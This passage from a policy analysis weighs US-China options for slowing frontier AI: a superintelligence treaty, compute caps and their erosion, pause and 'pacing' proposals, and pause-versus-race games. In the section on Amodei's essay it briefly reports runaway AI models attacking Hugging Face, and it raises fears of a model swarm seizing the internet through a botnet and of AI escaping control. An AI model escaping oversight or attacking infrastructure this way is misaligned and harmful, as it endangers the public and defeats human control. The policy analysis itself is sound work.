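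They also claim that Beijing favours limits because it is behind, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that Chinese state media have attacked American calls for a slowdown.

### Whether both governments would prefer a halt

The two governments' preferences depend on what they think superintelligence would do. If leaders believe it would kill its makers along with everyone else, nobody gains by building it first, and each side only needs to know that the other has stopped. If they believe the winner could control it, each would most like to continue while the other stops, and would be constantly tempted to break a treaty. Scher and colleagues think nobody could control it, so they call the incentive to cheat an illusion. Trump implied that someone can win when he said at the UN that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", though he was talking about AI in general.

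James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at a Brookings Institution discussion in October 2026 whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He replied, "The short answer is no." China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports his reasons: the two countries see the risks differently, and negotiators lack the data they would need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

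Governments could fix the shortage of data. Cold War negotiators could argue about missile numbers because each side had a rough count of the other's missiles. The early stages of MIRI's gradual route would provide comparable information about AI through disclosures about data centres and notices of large training runs. Lewis and the drafters could agree on most of those steps while disagreeing about whether they would ever lead to a treaty.

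Different views of the risk are harder to overcome, because inspections cannot make a government want a halt. The drafters predict that leaders will want one when they understand the danger, but the incidents of summer 2026 have not yet confirmed this. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* bases its optimism partly on Xi's July speech and on signs that both countries want to keep the most powerful models away from malign actors, but they could do that and still race each other. The claim about the governments' preferences has the least evidence of the four.

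### Scoring the treaty

Critics in each country can argue that the treaty favors the other. A common ceiling on training would hurt the United States more, since it has far more chips, but the rules on chips would hurt China more. Article VI requires the council's consensus for any transfer of chipmaking equipment, so Washington could keep blocking sales to China, and Article VIII restricts the research that Chinese companies would need to make better chips themselves. Companies could also keep running their existing models, which would preserve whatever lead the Americans had when the treaty began.

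| Test | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with Beijing's terms | 1 | Xi's speech of July 2026 supports human control and measures against loss of control, but neither endorses nor rejects a halt |
| Fit with the White House's terms | 0 | Trump's UN speech of September 2026 rejects international control of AI, and Bessent has said "We can't pause" |
| Whether the United States could bind itself | 0 | The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty, and the votes are not in sight |
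| Whether the costs fall evenly | 1 | Dodge and Hochberg expect limits to hurt the United States more, while the Chinese experts in Global Times see a slowdown as containment of China |
| Whether existing means could check compliance | 1 | Scher and colleagues expect agencies to find very large data centres but are unsure about those with 1,000 chips |

The total is 3 out of 10, and the lowest score is 0. The score for checking compliance is generous, since it assumes the two governments would close the gap in the rules on challenge inspections and could detect at least the larger violations of the research ban.

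The drafters admit that the political will is missing, so the low score does not refute them. Their claim that the treaty would be technically sufficient is easier to challenge. Inspections could be vetoed, agencies might miss small clusters, and a few people could do some research on ordinary computers. The treaty would probably slow progress toward superintelligence a great deal, but it could not guarantee the decades of delay that the drafters want.

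## A joint cap on computing power

The United States and China could adopt a compute cap without the rest of the superintelligence treaty. They would have to agree on the level of the cap and how to verify compliance, but they could leave out the ban on research and the clause that permits attacks on data centres.

### Why regulators look at chips

Ideally, a regulator would limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. Scher and colleagues therefore use training compute, which officials can measure in advance, as a stand-in. Waiting to test the finished model is risky because a dangerous one is hard to get rid of. The parameters of a leading open-weight model take up about one terabyte, and Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a government may have no way to prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

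Chips are also much easier to find than data or ideas. *Taking control* (2023), an early policy paper in favour of caps, points out that only a few data centres are large enough for frontier work. A handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, using lithography machines and memory from a handful of suppliers. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory. Barnett expects this to be much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, especially smuggled ones with no paperwork.

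A joint cap would work better for limiting how models are trained than how they are used. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of just a few can run it once it is trained.

### The thresholds, 2023 to 2025

*Taking control* called for the United States and Britain to cap domestic AI training immediately, but neither country adopted a cap. It also described a scenario in which most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023.

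Miotti and Wasil's treaty text appeared the same month as the summit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would ban the development, possession and use of any system above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24, developers would have to show that they used safeguards such as outside audits. An international agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

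Scher and colleagues kept the 10^24 FLOP figure in 2025, but their oversight starts at 10^22, ten times higher than in the 2023 text. Keeping that figure also loosened the ban, because developers had learned to get more from each operation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 would match one that took 9 × 10^24 two years earlier. Miotti and Wasil had expected this, which is why they proposed yearly reviews.

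### Three ways to share a limit

The drafts cap a single training run, but governments could also cap the total compute that a country holds. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States holds 100 units and China 15. Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership at the end of 2025 imply a ratio of about 100 to 7, before counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Design | United States | China | Cuts |
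|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling of 10 | 100 to 10 | 15 to 10 | 90% and 33% |
| Both countries halve | 100 to 50 | 15 to 7.5 | 50% each |
| Equal entitlements of 15 | 100 to 15 | Stays at 15 | 85% and none |
| Equal entitlements of 100 | Stays at 100 | May grow to 100 | None |

Washington would object most to the common ceiling, because it would give up 90 units and its whole lead in chips while China gave up five units. Beijing would lose a third of its compute but would match the United States. Fu Cong asked for something similar on nuclear weapons when he said the United States should come down to China's level.

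If both countries halved their compute, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would stay at 100 to 15, and Beijing would have agreed to that disadvantage. Japan accepted an unequal ratio in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of capital ships for every five of America's. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. A proportional cut can also do more harm to the country with less compute. If a frontier training run needed ten units, the United States could still do five at once with its remaining 50 units, but China could no longer do any with its 7.5. Both governments would also want to buy as many chips as possible before inspectors counted them.

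Equal entitlements require the leader to cut or the follower to catch up, and Washington has reason to refuse either. Cutting to 15 units would mean giving up 85 while China gave up none, and letting China reach 100 would mean abandoning export controls. Beijing would probably like the principle, but a right to 100 units is of little use to a country that cannot buy or make them.

Any cap on holdings also needs a rule for rented chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign data centres at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the American restrictions of November 2026. If a Chinese company rents American chips in Malaysia, Washington would want to count them toward China's cap, and Beijing could reply that China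 does not control them.

### How a fixed cap weakens

The threefold yearly fall comes from a 2024 study, and more recent estimates are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They found faster gains than earlier work had, though their results were broadly consistent with it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about sixfold a year for modern models. Barnett gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold.

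The table shows how these rates would affect a ban at 10^24 FLOP. The last column assumes that governments keep lowering the threshold so that the ban always forbids the same level of ability.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the unchanged ban allows after two years, in today's terms | Time until a ban of constant strictness reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
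| Sixfold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| Sixtyfold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 years |

The 10^22 mark matters because a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that Scher and colleagues would leave uninspected, can reach it in about a week. At the sixfold rate, a cap agreed today would have to be low enough by mid-2029 to prohibit a week of computing on clusters that nobody inspects.

Some evidence suggests that a cap would slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The benefits of both changes grow with the size of the training run, so gains of this kind would shrink if training runs stopped growing. But the finding rests partly on extrapolation, and it doesn't cover the reasoning models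 that have driven much of the progress since.

A cap would slow AI progress even if it were never lowered. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms together multiply the effective compute behind AI by about ten each year. If a cap froze hardware and spending while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same tenfold gain would take about two years, roughly halving the pace of progress. But Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a ceiling on training compute does not pause development, even if it is lower than what developers commonly use.

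A cap therefore has to keep falling to remain equally strict. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either government could weaken the cap by withholding its approval of a lower threshold. A safer design would write the yearly reductions into the agreement and require both governments to consent before stopping them. The two governments would then have to agree on a rate in advance, and the estimates differ by a factor of twenty.

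The governments would also need a way to raise the cap once it was safe. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development. He would let a country leave with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long and the remaining members would need time to stay ahead of a newcomer. This is more realistic than the proposal by Scher and colleagues, which requires twelve months' notice and the surrender of chips, but it would also let a member prepare in secret and leave quickly.

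### Compute spent after training

Developers can also improve a model's answers without training it further. A reasoning model does better on hard problems if it works on them for longer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute spent during use as a way to raise the quality of a system's output. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Running the finished model doesn't change its parameters, so it falls outside that definition, and a company could spend 10^26 FLOP on using a model it had trained with 10^24.

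Barnett thinks inspectors might also have to monitor how models are used, if running them with a lot of computing power made them dangerous. He adds that the largest amounts may only be feasible on big clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. But inspectors would have to learn what the models were doing there, and companies and armed forces would resist that far more than they would resist a count of chips.

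This gap in the cap favours the United States. If each country could train only up to 10^24 FLOP, American companies would still have many more chips for running models. They could set some of those models to work on AI research, which would lower the compute needed for training and so weaken the cap faster.

Developers might also split one large training run among many small clusters connected over the internet. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but he expects a competent adversary could evade the providers.

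### Who is ahead, and by how much

Each government's view of a cap depends on how far ahead it thinks the United States is, and the published measures differ enormously.

The gap is widest in hardware. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, uses satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye calculated how much heat the site's cooling equipment could remove, inferred how much power its computers draw, and matched this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They put the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed closely, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

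The gap in models is much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily.

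These figures can all be right. Colossus 2 and Horinger are single sites, so the 7% leaves out rented chips and all the other chips China owns. It also measures computing power rather than the quality of the resulting models, and a follower can build a good model with fewer chips by copying published methods or by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

Time lags depend on release dates. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day, though neither model changed. Raschka counts only models the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

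Percentages are the hardest to interpret, because a test stops distinguishing between models once they get nearly everything right. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a model's score rises with its ability along an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at the top. On a typical curve, one extra unit of ability raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a test of middling difficulty, but only from 95% to 98% on an easy one. The best models took nearly two years to gain one unit. A 3% gap could therefore mean a few weeks or a couple of years, depending on the tests.

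The choice of tests can even reverse the order. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points in October and Fable 5.1 53. Raschka used a different index from the same company, on which Kimi only matched Fable 5.1. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to ability on unfamiliar work.

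The hardware gap is large on any count. It is the most important factor for a cap on holdings but hardly matters for a cap on training runs. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, Horinger could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in hours, so a ban at that level would stop both countries from using most of their hardware for frontier training. American officials would be giving up an advantage that has so far produced a lead of months.

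### Sharing a limit during an embargo

The US government would be negotiating a shared limit while restricting China's supply of chips. In November 2026 it tightened the rules on rented chips, and American officials and companies also acted against smuggling and distillation (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

A joint cap can coexist with export controls. The United States signed SALT I with the Soviet Union in 1972 while a Western embargo restricted sales of advanced computers to Moscow. But the Soviet Union built its own missiles and had roughly as many as the United States, so the embargo did not determine how many it could build under the treaty. American export controls largely determine how much compute China can get. Under a common ceiling of 50 units, the United States would have to halve its holdings, while China would be allowed to more than triple its own. The controls would keep China well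 below the ceiling, so it would be accepting inspections in return for a right to expand that it couldn't use.

Export controls also make a cap harder to check in the long run. They give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and tracking new chips gets harder as more factories make them. Building that industry will take time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-speed memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of that memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

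### Trading chips for limits

A "chips for safety" bargain, in which China accepts a cap in exchange for chips, could ease the conflict. The chips could go to declared data centres, where inspectors would check that nobody exceeded the cap. China would get compute to run AI services across its economy, and Washington would get a view of Chinese training that it currently lacks. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* suggests that Chinese developers would want the chips, because the software for domestic ones is unstable and poorly documented.

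Washington's main worry is that it can't take the chips back. If China left the agreement after two years, it would keep everything it had bought. The quantities could be large. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest.

Beijing has the opposite worry, that Washington could cut off the supply at any time. American chip policy has changed repeatedly since 2022, and a country that relied on Nvidia would be exposed to the next change. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence, which fits Bessent's remark that they had ordered few H200s. The chips Washington is willing to sell may therefore no longer win much from China in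 a negotiation, and Congress is about to bar sales of the Blackwell chips that might.

Renting chips would address the American worry. Chinese companies could use advanced chips in a third country for as long as China kept to the cap, and Washington could end their access within hours if it cheated. Beijing would value rented chips less than its own for the same reason. But Washington has just blocked such rentals, and got nothing from China in return.

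### Scoring the cap

The scores below are for a legal cap on the size of training runs, since that is what the drafts propose.

| Test | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with Beijing's terms | 1 | No official text endorses or rejects a cap, but the 2025 action plan favours more computing power, and Hart reports a target of 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030 |
| Fit with the White House's terms | 0 | The administration rejects a slowdown of American frontier development |
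| Whether the United States could bind itself | 0 | A cap with legal force needs Congress, and the votes are not in sight |
| Whether the costs fall evenly | 1 | American companies would lose the use of their extra chips for frontier training but could still use them to run models |
| Whether existing means could check compliance | 1 | Satellites and inspectors can find the largest sites, but agencies may miss small clusters |

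The cap gets 3 out of 10, with a lowest score of 0, the same as the full treaty. An equal limit on each country's total computing power would get 2, because the United States would give up much more than China.

Checking holdings would also be hard. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If China promised to halve the site's compute, the new total of about 40,000 would still fall inside that range, so satellite images alone couldn't show whether it had kept the promise. Inspectors would have to count the chips on site. They would also need an agreed way to convert between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's, because their relative performance depends on the kind of arithmetic.

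A fixed cap on computing power would slow progress for a few years at most. To keep working, the cap would need yearly cuts, inspectors who could see what models were doing, and probably limits on research. That would make it about as hard to negotiate as the treaty it was meant to simplify. People are most likely to overrate a cap when they treat it as a single number that two presidents could agree on.

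## A coordinated pause or slowdown

A pause would spare the United States and China the hardest bargaining over a compute cap, because both would stop where they are instead of negotiating a ceiling that falls every year. Campaigners have asked for a pause since 2023. At first they wanted companies to stop training their largest models immediately, but their request has changed a great deal. By late 2026 the best-known advocate of slowing down, Dario Amodei, was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

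### From pause to pacing

The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.

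More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the companies did not pause. Four months later, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected them to stop.

The institute's statement of October 2025 dropped both the six months and the comparison with GPT-4. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and there was "strong public buy-in", as quoted in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, who worked for Obama and Biden; and Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The statement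 didn't mention thresholds, inspections or China, so people who disagreed about those could all support it.

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, published a report on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI (discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). According to Lawfare, the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. Fudan University points out that this would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to act under the same conditions, so both American and Chinese companies would have to take part. Anthropic's rivals, including those in China, could therefore prevent its commitment from ever taking effect.

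"Pacing" became the main term in July, when employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and later more than 1,300 people had signed. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division were among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for later coordination and did not call for a slower pace now. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague.

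Three years earlier, campaigners had called on every laboratory to stop immediately and had named a model as the limit. The employees asked a single government for preparations, and limited their request to AI research carried out by AI. This made the request much easier to support for people whose own companies would have to comply. It also postponed every question that the United States and China would have to negotiate, including how much to slow down, for how long, and how to check compliance.

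### Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to improve their models more slowly. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had thought this impossible, because autocracies would carry on while democracies slowed down. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research noticeably that summer and OpenAI's runaway models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of models could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

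The essay has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with help from their governments.
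- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and verifiable.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it. Musk endorsed the essay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no laboratory could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The first step doesn't slow AI development by itself, but it would let outsiders see whether a company had kept a later promise to slow down.

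Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He also thought the 2023 letter had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He believed that with today's models, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to people who ask what a pause is for, but it depends on researchers making fast progress in that time.

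In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Chinese commentators were similarly suspicious of American companies in general.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) rejects a pause outright and outlines an American law instead. The law would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. During that period, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors.

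A 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI progress by much less than the year or two Amodei wanted. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait. If it kept using 14-day waits throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland expects delays of about two weeks for the automation of AI research and four weeks for that of office work. Delaying a single pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks would gain only two or three days, because the company's researchers would keep working. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor for a 60-to-90-day wait to add a year.

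### Slowing down while holding China back

Amodei wrote that pacing AI development globally "will require cooperation with China". In the same essay, he warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", ABC News reports. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

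These requests make more sense alongside the steps they serve. Scher and colleagues estimate that China is about six months behind. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese ones carried on at full speed, the lead would be gone after a year, and the Americans would have gained six extra months. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, the United States needs either a longer lead or a slower China. Chip controls might provide both, so they support a slowdown among democracies.

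The export controls also get in the way of the third step. Beijing regards them as containment, and Amodei asks it to cooperate while they get tighter. In November he wanted to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", rather than present the controls as leverage, to be relaxed once China accepted inspections and a slower pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the three chip bills that Amodei supports. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop a president from offering China the chips it would most value in a bargain.

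Anthropic has long argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, so the position is at least consistent with its earlier ones. But it gives China little reason to join. A freelance policy adviser made a similar point about tone in a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), and thought it unrealistic to expect Beijing to join talks after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and "militarily existential".

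Amodei fears a Chinese lead because AI might be powerful enough to outweigh armies, factories and alliances. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why the United States should expect to control anything that powerful, given that Amodei also fears it could escape human control. A lead is worth having only while the leader controls the technology. Amodei could reply that AI will pass through a period when it is decisive in war and still controllable, and that democracies should be ahead during that period. The strength of that reply depends heavily on how long the period would last, which nobody knows.

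### Replies from Beijing and Washington

Beijing replied within two days. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The Commerce Ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in ...". As Stan notes, the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. The White House had not adopted Amodei's plan, and Trump had already played down calls for a slowdown.

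A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" designed to curb China and keep it out of global AI governance. But the editorial also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of "loss of control in global AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times objected to the terms and the author but accepted that the danger exists. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put Beijing's question more politely in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wants China's help while restricting its compute.

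Trump dismissed the calls, saying that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that he wanted to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI, wins". In Britain, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. Chinese state media saw the same essay as a plan to contain China, while Trump's supporters saw it as a plan to help China.

On 8 September, four days before the essay appeared, Bessent told an audience, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Unlike Trump's reply, Bessent's answer gave China's behaviour as the reason for not pausing. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's mind, but that he might also go on opposing a pause whatever China did.

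### When a pause is worth the risk

A simple model shows why the difference between those two meanings matters. Suppose each government must choose whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the government making the choice. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | The other side pauses | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
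| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that the other side pauses is *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. Both governments like a joint pause best, but both will race if each thinks the other has a 60% chance of pausing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which the players need confidence in each other but have no wish to cheat once they have it.

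If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Pausing is worth 4*p*, which is greater only if *p* is above 2, and a probability can't be above 1. A government would therefore race even if it were certain that the other had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because racing is worth the most when the other government is sure to pause.

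Inspections can help in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors have a two-in-three chance of catching a cheat early, after which both sides race and get 2. Racing alone is then worth 3 on average instead of 5, and the side that paused can expect about 1.3 instead of 0. Pausing becomes the better choice if the other side is more than 40% likely to pause. Good inspections therefore expose cheats and also make an honest government less afraid of being the only one to stop.

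The model leaves out a lot, including third countries and the chance to change course each month, but it is still useful for sorting out what people claim. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma because none can risk slowing down alone. But Anthropic's offer to stop if others did suggests a stag hunt, because a company in a true prisoner's dilemma would keep going even if its rivals stopped.

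### Which case the governments think they are in

Trump talks as though the US would gain most by racing while China pauses. If whoever wins AI wins everything, a Chinese pause is a chance to pull ahead, and no assurance about China's conduct would persuade him to pause too. Many American policymakers and think tanks reason the same way, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. They expect that the first country to build something like human-level AI will gain a lasting strategic advantage.

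Bessent's remark fits the stag hunt if he thinks China is very unlikely to pause, and evidence could in principle change his mind. But he later said that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous models, which sounds more like Trump's view, so it would be rash to base a negotiation on one sentence.

A joint pause at present levels would leave China behind, although Chinese officials usually talk as though cooperation would be best for everyone. Suppose this lowers the value of a joint pause to Beijing from 4 to 3 in the first table. Pausing is then worth 3*p* and racing 2 + *p*, so pausing is never better, even if Beijing is sure that the Americans have stopped. A pause that let Chinese companies catch up first would be worth more to Beijing and less to Washington.

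Better information about the danger would change how both governments value racing and pausing. If leaders came to believe that racing while the other side paused would probably end in loss of control, they would prefer a joint pause, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. Campaigners try to bring about this change by publicising accidents, which is a more promising approach than appealing to trust.

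### The case for stopping first

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants American companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for China to do the same. The pause would gain time and show China that Washington is serious, and the United States would then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but no faster than they needed to stay ahead.

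Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and his second essay mentions international coordination only briefly. Lifland expects safety work to take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China will probably be necessary, and he would use up some of the lead trying to get one.

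Stopping first is a good strategy in a stag hunt. Beijing would no longer have to guess whether the United States would pause, and its estimate of the chance could rise well above two-thirds. In a prisoner's dilemma, stopping first would give China its best outcome for as long as the pause lasted. That loss would be limited, because a two-month pause would shrink the American lead by roughly two months and the United States could then resume. But Beijing would have to believe that American laboratories had really stopped, including in secret government projects, and it has no way to check. A president would also have to accept the domestic blame if China used the two months to catch up.

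OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training of new models on their own after the incidents of July 2026, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. These short pauses were for repairing particular systems, and they don't show that either company would stop for long while its competitors kept working.

### Plans that prepare for a slowdown

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, recommended five results that fell well short of a pause:

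- An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
- A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, narrow at first, that would require both sides to slow down in future.
- A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.
- A joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on alignment and control.
- A statement by Trump and Xi about loss of control.

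The two governments agreed on something close to the first that month. The definition would be the most valuable of the rest, because it would settle in advance what sort of discovery should make both countries slow down, and its key phrase comes from Beijing's conditions. It would also be the hardest to agree on. American officials see distillation as a security matter, while Chinese officials see it as ordinary business, and each side could try to word the definition to cover the other's behaviour.

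Publishing safety research requires the least trust. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might benefit even if China did not reciprocate, since Chinese developers could use the methods to make their own models safer. The center would exclude other proprietary technology from the exchange. Separating the two may be hard in practice, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product.

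The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, is warier of slowing down but still wants the government to prepare. It proposes "if-then" pacing, in which experts would first decide which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety work or into new uses for existing models. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

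Several of IFP's 23 recommendations concern verification, though none of these would commit either country to slow down. A consortium led by the Commerce Department's model testers would build hardware for testing monitoring methods, run prize competitions and construct a fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign compute without permission. American negotiators would use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of checking them.

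This is the most useful of the intermediate plans, because a compute cap or a treaty would need the same inspection tools. IFP also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which could damage the talks it recommends. But it asks much less of Beijing than Amodei does. Chinese officials would refuse to slow down during an embargo, but they might still work on guidelines.

If governments agree only to prepare, AI may pass the threshold before they have chosen it. IFP partly acknowledges this weakness when it asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stayed exponential. Politicians can also announce a working group to avoid doing anything else. The plan works only if somebody sets deadlines for the thresholds and the prototypes.

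### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Both governments are reluctant to slow down, and American antitrust law is an obstacle to the companies agreeing to do so by themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks a lot like one.

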